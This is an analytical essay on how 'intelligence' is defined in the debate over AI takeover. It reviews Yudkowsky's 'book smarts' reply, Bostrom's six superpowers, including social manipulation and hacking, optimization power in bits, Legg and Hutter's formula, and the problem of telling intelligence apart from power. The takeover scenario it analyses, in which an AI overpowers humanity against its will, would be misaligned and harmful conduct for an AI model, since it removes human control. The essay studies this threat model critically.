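# Academic ability or general competence: two meanings of "intelligence" in the debate over AI takeover

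## What is the dispute over the word "intelligence"?

The warning that advanced AI could take control of the world from humanity rests partly on the claim that a machine much more intelligent than people would also be much more powerful. Critics of the warning think this claim overrates intelligence, and they point out that clever people mostly do not run the world. Proponents answer that the critics have mistaken intelligence for book smarts.

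Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, gave the latest version of this answer in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under the heading *Isn't intelligence overrated?* they paraphrase an unnamed critic who says that many of the most successful humans are charismatic politicians, CEOs or pop stars, and that nerds, though better at some things, "don't run the world". Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but by intelligence they mean "the property that separates humans from mice", whereas the critic means what separates nerds from jocks. They add that charisma comes from the brain, as engineering skill does, so their definition covers both.

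### Where intelligence enters the takeover argument

A simple version of the takeover argument has four steps:

1. Developers build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task, social skill included.
2. Its greater intelligence gives it power, the ability to bring about what it aims at in the world. (This is the step in dispute.)
3. Its aims conflict with continued human control.
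4. It gains control over humanity's future against humanity's will, and people cannot prevent it. This outcome is an AI takeover.

Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes a 1965 passage in which the mathematician Irving John Good imagined a machine that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

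The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates how intelligence can lead to power by comparing humans with other animals. Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. A machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence could put humans in the gorillas' position. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes takeover as the risk of AI systems that are misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. Even a badly misaligned system would be fairly harmless if its intelligence gave it no power.

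Bostrom makes the longer case in the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that human brains have a slightly expanded set of faculties compared with those of other animals, and that this lets people pass on culture more efficiently. Knowledge and technology therefore accumulate over generations, and have led to space flight and hydrogen bombs. He concludes that anything with much more than human intelligence would plausibly be "extremely powerful", since it could accumulate knowledge faster, invent faster and plan better. He then lists six tasks at which a system might excel: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economically productive work. He calls skill at one of these tasks a superpower, but according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, only if it substantially exceeds the combined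 capabilities of the rest of global civilisation.

Bostrom's list shows why the meaning of "intelligence" matters to the argument. Suppose that developers build a machine with superhuman skill at mathematics and science but no particular gift for anything else. Concluding that it would gain power requires a further argument, and the critic's examples of unworldly professors count against that argument. If the machine is also better than any human at persuasion and strategy, the professors are no longer counterexamples, because nobody thinks they have those skills. But the claim that developers will build this second machine assumes much more than the claim that they will build the first.

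### Academic ability and general competence

In the narrow sense, intelligence means academic ability, which is skill at abstract reasoning, science and tests. This is roughly what IQ tests measure and what people usually mean by "book smarts". In the broad sense, it means general competence, the capacity of a mind to achieve goals across many kinds of task, including social, strategic and practical ones. Both differ from power, which can also come from money, weapons, office or the cooperation of others. For example, winning an election gives a politician far more power without making them more competent.

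IQ is a score on a standardised test of reasoning. Test makers scale the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation 15, which puts about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115 and about 2 per cent above 130. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, and the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed early in the twentieth century that a single general factor, g, explains this. Statisticians extract g from the correlations between test scores. g typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on any one test, and psychologists often treat an IQ score as an estimate of a person's g. Psychologists know much less about what causes the correlations.

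Because g is derived from differences between people, it does not measure what all people share. If everyone alive had identical scores on every test, there would be no correlations from which to extract g, but humanity could still build rockets. IQ is similarly hard to apply to machines. Bostrom grants that people with an IQ of 130 are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to excel at school and in a range of demanding jobs. But if someone established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, nobody would know what the AI could do. It might have a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for solving test questions and very little else.

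So proponents have a decent reason for not using the psychologists' measure, but it is less clear whether they have replaced it with anything equally definite. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his book, calls this definition "provocative but fuzzy". Critics have also had trouble defining the word. Another response to Bostrom, *machine learning futures 6* (2016), includes a correction in which the author admits to having defined intelligence sloppily and adds that the definition holds only "for a given task". That qualification moves the definition away from general competence, which is about performance across tasks.

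### The "book smarts" reply from 2006 to 2025

The reply is about twenty years old. Yudkowsky set it out in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Citations usually use the book's publication year, Yudkowsky (2008), but the draft, Yudkowsky (2006), is dated 31 August 2006, which makes it older than the 2007 essay that people often quote for the same point.

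In the draft, Yudkowsky complains that the word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein instead of humans as a species. They picture a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire CEO with an IQ of merely 120. He grants that qualities other than book smarts contribute to success among people, such as enthusiasm, social skills, education, musical talent and rationality, but says that all of these are cognitive. Social skills reside in the brain, he argues, and chimpanzees do not become CEOs or professors. He considers differences in g among humans small, like "millimeter height differences among a species of giants".

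Yudkowsky worried that people who confuse general intelligence with g will underestimate what AI could do, for good as well as ill. He thought even the phrase "artificial superintelligence" may suggest "book-smarts-in-a-box", a machine superb at chess or abstract mathematics. That picture leaves out superhuman persuasion, the ability to predict and manipulate social situations, and long-term strategy.

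He then considers whether the statesman Otto von Bismarck would make a better model than Einstein, and rejects this as the same error in reverse. The entire range from village idiot to Einstein, or from village idiot to Bismarck, is, he says, a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. This claim about scale is separate from the claim that social skill belongs to intelligence, and it matters more to the takeover argument. Bismarck unified Germany but did not take over the world, and a machine with exactly his gifts might not either. Proponents need the machine to be as far outside the human range as humans are outside the range of other animals.

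The fact that no chimpanzee runs a company is good evidence that running one takes a human brain, but weaker evidence that a mind well above the human level would be correspondingly better at it. Including education in the list is also odd, since education depends on teachers, schools and books as well as on the pupil's brain.

"The Power of Intelligence" (Yudkowsky, 2007) makes the point by describing "squishy things" that evolved without armour, claws or venom and went on to leave footprints on the Moon. Yudkowsky attributes the error to what people associate with the word. They hear "intelligence", think of "booksmarts", and picture a chess grandmaster who can't get a date or a college professor who can't survive outside academia. He says he has observed that this reaction, in the first half-second, often determines what they think of an intelligence explosion. He objects that people who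 say professional success takes more than intelligence talk "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain".

The kidney joke doesn't show that charisma is part of intelligence, because hunger and sleep also depend on the brain and nobody counts them as intelligence. To qualify, a trait has to help its owner achieve goals across a range of situations. Charisma probably does, so the reply survives the objection.

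Both the 2006 draft and the essay then move from traits to possessions. Yudkowsky responds to the remark that intelligence is no match for a gun by saying that guns did not grow on trees. When asked where an AI would get money, he answers that the first humans did not find any in the forest and that the species imagined money into existence. This is a different kind of claim from the one about charisma, because an orator's charm is a feature of one person's brain, while a gun is the product of a great many people over centuries. The gun is evidence of what the species, or its accumulated culture, can do, and weaker evidence of what one very intelligent individual could do alone.

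In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warns against a "common assumption" that a superintelligent machine would be like a very clever but nerdy human being, with book smarts but no social savvy, logical but neither intuitive nor creative. He suspects that people get this idea from seeing that the computers of 2014 calculate well but miss social context, and that people who are good with computers tend to be nerds themselves. That autumn, Chen (2014) reported in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* Bostrom's view that we picture such machines as particularly clever maths nerds. In her paraphrase, the real danger is a powerful, nonhuman agent "that lacks common sense". This is in slight tension with the 2025 supplement, which lists a lack of common sense among the stereotypical weaknesses of the Hollywood nerd.

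Bostrom allows that an AI at an early stage might well resemble "an IQ nerd". The skill it most needs at that stage is improving AI, which is presumably close to mathematics, programming and engineering. But he argues that an AI good enough at improving itself could then develop whatever it lacked, including empathy and political acumen. While Yudkowsky's reply is largely about what the word "intelligence" means, Bostrom's is a prediction that one kind of ability can produce the others, and it could turn out false. Bostrom acknowledges some of this uncertainty when he says it is not clear whether a system could have some of the six superpowers and remain unable, for a significant period, to acquire the rest.

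By 2025 the reply had become shorter and its meaning of intelligence wider. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they mean everything that separates human brains from mouse brains, not "artificial book smarts". That includes the power that took people to the Moon, an orator's power to move a crowd to tears, and a soldier's power to aim a rifle deftly. Few people on either side would ordinarily call marksmanship intelligence. Under this wider meaning, the example of the awkward genius no longer counts against the reply. But a machine must also have far more abilities to count as intelligent, and proponents have to show that developers are likely to build one that has them.

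### Does the reply describe the critics, and does it settle anything?

None of these passages names a critic who makes the mistake. Yudkowsky writes of what "people say", Bostrom of a common assumption, and the supplement of claims that its authors "sometimes run into". The evidence that critics doubt the takeover scenario because they picture a professor is Yudkowsky's own experience of talking to people. He may be right about many of those conversations, but only reading the published arguments against the scenario can show whether the critics who wrote them were also thinking of professors.

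Even if everyone adopts the broad meaning, a disagreement remains. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book by a computer scientist at New York University, objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Like the proponents, he uses the broad meaning and compares species, but he notes that the much larger growth in brain size and complexity that came before humans had no such spectacular effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to stand to us as we stand to mice, and Davis asks what follows if it stands to us as an elephant stands to a mouse. He doubts how much additional success a given increase in general competence brings, and pointing out that charisma comes from the brain does not address that doubt.

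## How do proponents define intelligence, and can it be measured?

Davis's doubt is about how much additional success a given increase in general competence brings. Answering that requires a way to measure the increase, and IQ cannot do this for machines. Yudkowsky has proposed a mathematical measure that might, and the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have proposed another. Bostrom's verbal definitions give no numerical measure, and neither does the definition in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book.

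### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky set out his measure in a blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). If he thinks that someone is very intelligent, and he knows something about what they want, he expects the world to end up in a state that they prefer, even if he cannot foresee how they will get it there. Optimization power expresses how improbable such a state would be if nobody were aiming for it. The calculation has four steps:

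1. Rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences.
2. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, including that one.
3. Divide by the total number of possible outcomes.
4. Take the negative base-2 logarithm, which gives the optimization power in bits.

If the agent gets its second favourite of eight possible outcomes, two of the eight are at least that good, so the score is −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. If only one outcome in a million is at least as good as the one achieved, the score is about 19.9 bits. Each extra bit halves the chance that a random pick would do as well. Yudkowsky uses the logarithm because the plain fractions quickly become extremely small. For example, randomly shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

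A single outcome can also be due to luck. A gambler who bets on one number at a fair roulette wheel with 37 pockets, and wins, scores 5.2 bits without any skill. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later post that reviews several measures, defines the optimization power of an action as the average over the outcomes it might lead to. Averaging removes most of the effect of luck. The gambler scores 0 on 36 spins out of 37, so the average is about 0.14 bits a spin, while someone who had rigged the wheel would score 5.2 bits every time.

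Yudkowsky told a commenter that he did not equate intelligence with this number, the bits of optimization in one arbitrary domain. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "efficient" means corrected for the resources used. In another post that week, he added that a good definition should allow for creative shortcuts. He wrote that in real life nothing forbids a chess player from plucking the opponent's queen off the board. By the same reasoning, a player who talked the opponent into resigning would get full credit for the win.

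### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the definitions that psychologists and other experts had given of human intelligence and looked for what they had in common. Their summary is that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

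The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives its next action, or the probability of each possible action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe next and of how much reward it will get. The reward represents the goal, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.
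- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it in a loop, while a long random string generally has no description much shorter than itself. The length depends on which idealised computer, the reference machine, runs the program.
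- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Σ adds up the weighted rewards, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter weight environments because there are infinitely many of them, and equal weights would not give a finite total. They give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests also reward a preference for simple hypotheses. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

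To see how the weights work, suppose only three environments exist, and a professor and a diplomat can expect the rewards below. The numbers are invented, and real complexities would be far larger.

| Environment | K(μ) | Weight | Professor's expected reward | Diplomat's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a biased coin | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Playing chess | 4 | 1/16 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
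| Negotiating a treaty | 6 | 1/64 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The professor's score is 0.9/4 + 0.9/16 + 0.1/64, or about 0.283. The diplomat's is 0.8/4 + 0.5/16 + 0.9/64, or about 0.245. So the professor is rated more intelligent, although the diplomat does nine times as well at the treaty and has the higher plain average (0.73 against 0.63). The treaty has the smallest weight because the other people in it make it the most complex environment.

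The effect is much stronger with realistic complexities. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way of comparing agents, notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but that those at or below 100 almost completely determine an agent's score. A computer uses about 100 bits to store a dozen letters. A program that imitated a human negotiator would presumably be far longer, so skill at persuading people would directly add almost nothing to an agent's score.

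It might still contribute indirectly. Legg and Hutter point out that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, which suggests a general ability to learn. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low because it can only play chess. Even a crude program that records which actions have brought reward gets a higher score, since it can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere. But it is a prediction that a good general learner would also learn to handle people, much like Bostrom's prediction that a self-improving "IQ nerd" would acquire political acumen. Legg and Hutter do not know how well humans would score. They suggest that people might do no better than some machine-learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain specialises in processing input from the human senses.

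### Planning, prediction and steering

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves intelligence undefined. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three different conceptions of intelligence in his book and considers this the biggest problem with his argument. On page 22, intelligence is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do. On pages 70 and 76, Bostrom treats it as a quantity along a single dimension. On page 107, it is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (working out the steps that lead to a goal). These conceptions are not equivalent, because a machine could plan superbly and still be unable to do many of the things people do. Whether such varied skills form one quantity is an empirical question.

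Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The definition on page 107 suits this earlier thesis because skill at planning implies nothing about what the plan is for.

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence similarly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, dividing its work into predicting the world and steering it. The columnist Rahul Matthan (2025), in *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems*, explains predicting as accurately guessing what will happen, and steering as taking the actions that lead to a chosen outcome. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that two minds that are extremely good at predicting will make similar predictions, since there is only one reality to predict,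 while two that are extremely good at steering may steer toward different outcomes.

An examiner can score a forecast against what happens without knowing what the forecaster wants, but to score steering, the examiner has to know what outcome the agent was aiming for.

All of these definitions can cover persuasion and strategy, because none of them restricts the means by which an agent reaches its goal. Yudkowsky's optimization power depends only on the outcome, so winning an election through speeches counts as much as winning it through arithmetic. Legg and Hutter treat culture as part of the agent's environment, which in their formula may contain other people. Bostrom's page 22 version includes persuasion because humans do it. Strategy qualifies directly under his page 107 version and under prediction and steering. Persuasion qualifies under both as an application, because the speaker predicts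 how listeners will react to different words and chooses the ones that will produce the desired result. Bostrom's single dimension covers persuasion only if persuasive skill rises along with whatever the dimension measures.

The definitions disagree about charm that doesn't come from skill. If a candidate wins votes by being handsome, the outcome counts for as many bits as if skill had won them, but good looks aren't part of the candidate's skill at planning.

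### Choosing what to count

Measuring optimization power requires deciding what the possible outcomes are, and that decision can change the result. Suppose an applicant gets a job for which 99 other people also applied. If the possible outcomes are "gets the job" and "does not get the job", the success represents 1 bit. If there is a separate outcome for each of the hundred applicants getting the job, the same success represents 6.6 bits. Yudkowsky recognises that the calculation needs a "measure" over outcomes, a rule for how much each one counts, but he does not say how to choose it.

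*Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces counting with probabilities. The score depends on how likely an outcome at least this good would have been by default, for example if the agent had not acted. Suppose that, of the eight outcomes, the best had a default probability of 1 per cent and the second best 4 per cent. Achieving the second best is then worth −log₂(0.05), or 4.3 bits, instead of 2. This is an improvement because an agent gets more credit for achieving something that was unlikely by default.

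But someone has to supply the default probabilities. A commenter on the post observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". Anyone who knows that tacos are rare in deserts already knows most of what makes the task hard. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky's measure as an application of Bayesian probability. On this reading, it measures how surprising the result would be to an observer if no optimizer were at work, so it depends on what the observer believes. This answer is coherent, but it means that two observers with different beliefs can give the same agent different scores without either being mistaken.

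Another problem is that the measure uses only the order of preferences, so achieving the second-best of three outcomes scores 0.6 bits whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include how much better one outcome is than another, but finds that adding a terrible outcome with no chance of happening can then make the score arbitrarily low.

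The other problem is that an observer may not know the preferences at all. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, so a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would have achieved 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that an observer should assume a mind with a goal only when the assumption makes later events easier to predict. This test rules out the coin tosses, but works best for agents that someone has watched for a long time.

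### The uniform string and the MP3

In 2008 a reader objected that optimization power does not track difficulty, and compared two tasks. One is to output ten million bits such that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, out of 2^10,000,000 possible strings, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. The other task is to output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits. Yet a few lines of code will produce the uniform string, and composing a song is much harder. (Yudkowsky's reply speaks of alternating bits, a task that also has exactly two solutions and therefore the same score.)

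Yudkowsky answered that the string seems easy because the reader's mind invents the short program at once, without apparent effort. For a searcher who tries strings at random and learns only whether each one passes, the string really is harder to find than the song. Yudkowsky said the reader was thinking of how impressive a solution is to humans, a more complicated notion that he thought should be built on top of optimization. He had made a similar point in the original post about Deep Blue, whose programmers did their work once, while the machine has to search for good moves in every game.

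He is right about blind search, but a further comment pointed out that if the tester graded each attempt instead of just passing or failing it, a searcher could improve the string step by step and would finish it long before the song. Bits measure how rare success is among all the possibilities. A problem with very rare solutions can still be easy if it has a pattern that a mind can exploit, so a high score on one task is poor evidence of intelligence. Yudkowsky's requirement that the optimization be cross-domain helps, since no single trick works everywhere, but he gave no rule for combining the bits from different domains. He allowed that he might have to settle for ranking some minds above others without putting a number on any of them.

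### Uncomputable, and dependent on the machine

Legg and Hutter do have a rule for combining domains, but nobody can carry it out, because its weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute for every environment. They reply that a definition is not a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so people run many statistical checks instead, without changing the definition to match. Legg and Hutter suggest that a tester could similarly generate random programs as environments, see how the agent does in each, and weight the results by the programs' length. To make the weights computable, they propose replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also takes a program's running time into account.

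This reply is reasonable, but the one existing example does not help proponents much. Legg and Hutter knew of only one formal definition that had produced a usable test, the C-Test of José Hernández-Orallo, which also relies on a computable measure of complexity. The test taker continues letter sequences such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. This looks like part of an IQ test and measures academic ability. Legg and Hutter make much the same complaint, that the test taker never has to act on anything, while success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

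The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem because it can reverse the ranking of two agents. Switching machines changes the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. But each bit halves or doubles an environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits can change that weight by a factor of about a million. In the toy case, suppose another machine has a built-in routine for treaties and needs a longer program for coins, so that the two complexities are swapped. The professor's score falls to 0.095, the diplomat's rises to 0.269, and the diplomat now ranks as more intelligent.

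Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that the ranking of agents could change in this way, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large the effect can be for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score. Their proof uses an environment in which only the first action matters. An agent that starts with the action AIXI would choose never gets any reward, while an agent that starts with any other action gets the maximum reward for ever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment almost all of the weight, so AIXI scores close to 0 and every agent that begins differently scores close to 1. They also show that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some reference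 machine gives it a score very close to the maximum. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the ones in their main proofs unnatural. The result would matter less if someone could say which machines are natural, but Leike and Hutter report that the one serious attempt to find out failed. They still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI, relative to a choice of machine.

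The choice of reference machine matters much less for prediction than for action. When an ideal predictor forecasts a sequence that a computer could generate, changing the reference machine changes its number of mistakes by at most a constant. Agents have no such guarantee, because an agent that wrongly predicts harm from an action never takes it and so never discovers the error. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another page of their supplement, that computer science has already solved such questions as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. That is a fair claim about prediction, but the choice of machine remains open for steering, the half of their definition on which a takeover would depend.

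Even with a natural machine, the formula would have critics. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski (2025) welcome the idea of tying intelligence to performance in many environments, but they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They point out that atoms combine into planets, and people into families, firms and nations. If they are right, the formula gives least weight to the sort of environment in which an AI takeover would happen.

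### What the definitions can do without a number

One way to avoid the weights is to rank one agent above another only when the first does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, which decision theorists call dominance. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all possible environments, because for every way of behaving, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes departures from it. But people care about a much shorter list of tasks, and on a short list one agent can easily dominate another. An adult dominates a toddler at arithmetic, cooking and negotiation, however much weight each task gets.

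In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares roughly define superintelligence as AI that neither individual humans nor groups of humans can compete with in any practically important domain. Such a machine would outperform humans however those domains were weighted. They use "superhuman AI" more loosely, for AI that is clearly better overall than the most competent humans. Top humans may still win at a few tasks, in which case it matters which tasks those are. They call both definitions very rough but good enough for their book, and draw a comparison with chess, where nobody can name the day computers reached human level, but that day had passed by the time they could easily beat the world champion.

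A machine that excels only at mathematics and science is not generally competent under any of these definitions, except perhaps Bostrom's single dimension, so proponents cannot cite its test scores as proof that superintelligence has arrived. There is some evidence that general competence is a real property. Bees build hives but cannot build dams, whereas humans, whose brains evolved when people were chipping handaxes, later invented nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that some common ability underlies such different achievements, and they maintain that their core arguments do not require anyone to understand it.

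That may be true of the claim that AI will eventually surpass people, but it is less true of claims about how far apart levels of intelligence are. When Yudkowsky calls the human range a small dot, he is comparing it with a much longer range, and neither his measure nor Legg and Hutter's has produced a figure for either range. Davis's question about mice and elephants also needs a scale. Without one, both sides have to argue from what particular people, animals and machines have done.

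## Does the broad meaning make intelligence the same thing as power?

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the people who have achieved the most of their goals should be the most intelligent, and many of them are dictators. In the essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, which is nearly Legg and Hutter's definition. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition "Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived".

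He could have used a narrower meaning, such as skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. But the most powerful people are not the best at this. Patel guesses, without giving figures, that extreme power may correlate with that skill even less than with height. So proponents of the claim that greater intelligence brings greater power seem to have two bad options. The broad meaning reduces the claim to "power brings power", while the narrow meaning makes it substantial but apparently false of people. Patel does not conclude that AI is harmless, and he grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He objects to treating a machine that is superhuman at science and technology as if it also had those skills and drives.

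The first half of this dilemma goes back to 2008. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the post in which Yudkowsky proposed his measure in bits, wrote that it was not yet clear what distinguished the measure from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. In his reply, Yudkowsky attributed the comment to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who wrote for the same blog and would soon debate him at length on the future of AI.

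The objection is right about the measure as it was defined that day. Suppose a thousand people want the same painting, and one of them, a billionaire, outbids the rest. If each was equally likely to get it by default, the billionaire scores about 10 bits just by spending money, while a much cleverer bidder with fifty dollars scores zero.

Another reader suggested that wealth is just outsourced intelligence, since someone who buys an iPhone is using the intelligence of the engineers who designed it. That is true of the iPhone, but it doesn't help to distinguish intelligence from power. If a buyer gets credit for the engineers' intelligence, a dictator gets credit for the intelligence of everyone who obeys him, and Stalin again ranks among the most intelligent people.

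### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky answered the next day by dividing optimization power by the resources the agent used. Under this definition, intelligence is how well an agent uses its resources, and optimization power describes its raw impact. He accepted that when two equally intelligent minds compete, the one with more resources usually wins, so he did not treat intelligence and power as the same thing.

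He also needed the correction to deal with evolution, which has designed eyes and wings but has been extremely slow and wasteful. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he wrote that human engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would make products overwhelmingly superior to biology. A measure that ignored resources might rate natural selection as more intelligent than the engineers.

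Hanson objected that simply dividing optimization by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky largely agreed. Yudkowsky gave the example of one mind that gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion computing operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably better designed.

Comparing the two minds with blind guessing shows how unequal they could be. Suppose each guess takes one operation. The best of a trillion random guesses will typically be about a one-in-a-trillion result, worth about 40 bits, so the first mind has done no better than chance. Doubling the number of guesses adds only one bit, but the second mind gained 40 bits from the same doubling, so it hit a target about a trillion times smaller. Dividing bits by operations hides this difference because bits are logarithms and operations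 are not. It also gives very small efforts high scores. A program that makes a thousand random guesses will get about 10 bits, and its ratio of bits to operations is 250 million times higher than that of either mind.

Yudkowsky admitted that the division was "handwaving". He meant it to draw attention to resources, not to produce a useful figure. He said he was really proposing an ordering in which one mind ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources.

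Hanson wanted to use a production function instead, the economist's formula for how much a system produces at a particular task, given its inputs and features. For an election campaign, the output might be votes, and the inputs might be money, staff and the candidate's skill. An economist can then ask how many more votes the campaign would win if one input rose and the others stayed the same. Yudkowsky replied that this rate is also a ratio, extra output divided by extra resources, and asked whether it was really so much less naive. Hanson's method is less naive in one respect, because it does not assume that twice the resources should bring twice the result. But it needs more data. As a commenter pointed out, to compare Yudkowsky's two minds, someone would have to find out what the first could do with two trillion operations and the second with one trillion.

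Yudkowsky's better objection was about the units. Economists use market prices to compare different inputs and outputs, but the products of thought are hard to add up this way. For example, two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Prices also depend on the judgement of the people who trade, so they don't help answer a question like "How smart is a human economy?" He left it to economists to explain how production theory could do better.

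The two men then argued about whose concepts deserved more trust. Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary* reports that Hanson called optimization power an almost entirely unvetted concept and said that new concepts should be tested on familiar cases before unfamiliar ones. Yudkowsky conceded that this was a strong point, but replied that economists had built and tested all their models on people with human brains, and that in those models nobody's brain ever gets bigger or faster. He had earlier asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund, to make the similar point that market data on the value of IQ covers only differences among humans.

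I think Hanson offers the better way to separate intelligence from resources, but Yudkowsky is right that nobody has the data to apply it to minds very different from ours.

### Two politicians with the same office

A hypothetical example shows how the separation works. Suppose two politicians, Vera and Walter, each try to get a hundred bills through parliament. With small resources, each has a million dollars, a junior ministry and ten allies. With large resources, each has ten million dollars, a senior ministry and fifty allies. The table gives invented figures for the number of bills each would pass.

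| | Small resources | Large resources |
|---|---|---|
| Vera | 40 | 85 |
| Walter | 20 | 60 |

If both start with small resources, Vera passes twice as many bills as Walter. Suppose a patron then gives Walter, but not Vera, the money, the ministry and the allies in the second column. Walter now passes 60 bills to her 40, so he is more powerful. He is still less competent at passing bills, because Vera would pass 85 with the same resources. Comparing two people with equal resources measures their competence at the task, and comparing them with the resources they actually have measures their power. To assess general competence, an examiner would have to repeat the equal-resources comparison with other tasks, such as running a business or designing a bridge.

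Real results might not rank one person above the other. If Walter passed 90 bills with large resources, he would be better than Vera at using a big organisation but worse at using a small one. A production function can show this difference, which a single score would leave out.

Legg and Hutter's formula already makes part of the correction. It puts every agent in the same set of environments, so no agent starts with more money or a higher office than another. But it doesn't limit how much computation an agent can use, and computation is the resource that matters most for an AI.

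We can judge Stalin in roughly the same way. In 1922 he became General Secretary of the Communist Party, an administrative post that gave him great influence over appointments. In mid-1924, a few months after Lenin's death, the Politburo had seven full members. Trotsky was still in charge of the army, and Zinoviev led both the Leningrad party and the Communist International. The seven members' resources were unequal but close enough for a meaningful comparison. By the end of 1930, Stalin was the only one of them left on the Politburo.

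His skill at winning that contest counts as intelligence in the broad sense. He chose allies, predicted what his rivals would do and judged when to turn on them better than people who began with comparable resources. Afterwards he commanded a secret police, an army and an industrial economy. What he achieved with them is much weaker evidence of his intelligence, because another person in the same office could have done much of it.

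It is hard to draw an exact line between skill and resources. Stalin's control over appointments was a resource in 1924, but he had obtained the post that gave him this control two years earlier, presumably in part through skill. An examiner who assesses him from 1922 will therefore credit him with more skill than one who starts in 1924. The same problem arises with anyone whose past successes provided the resources for later ones.

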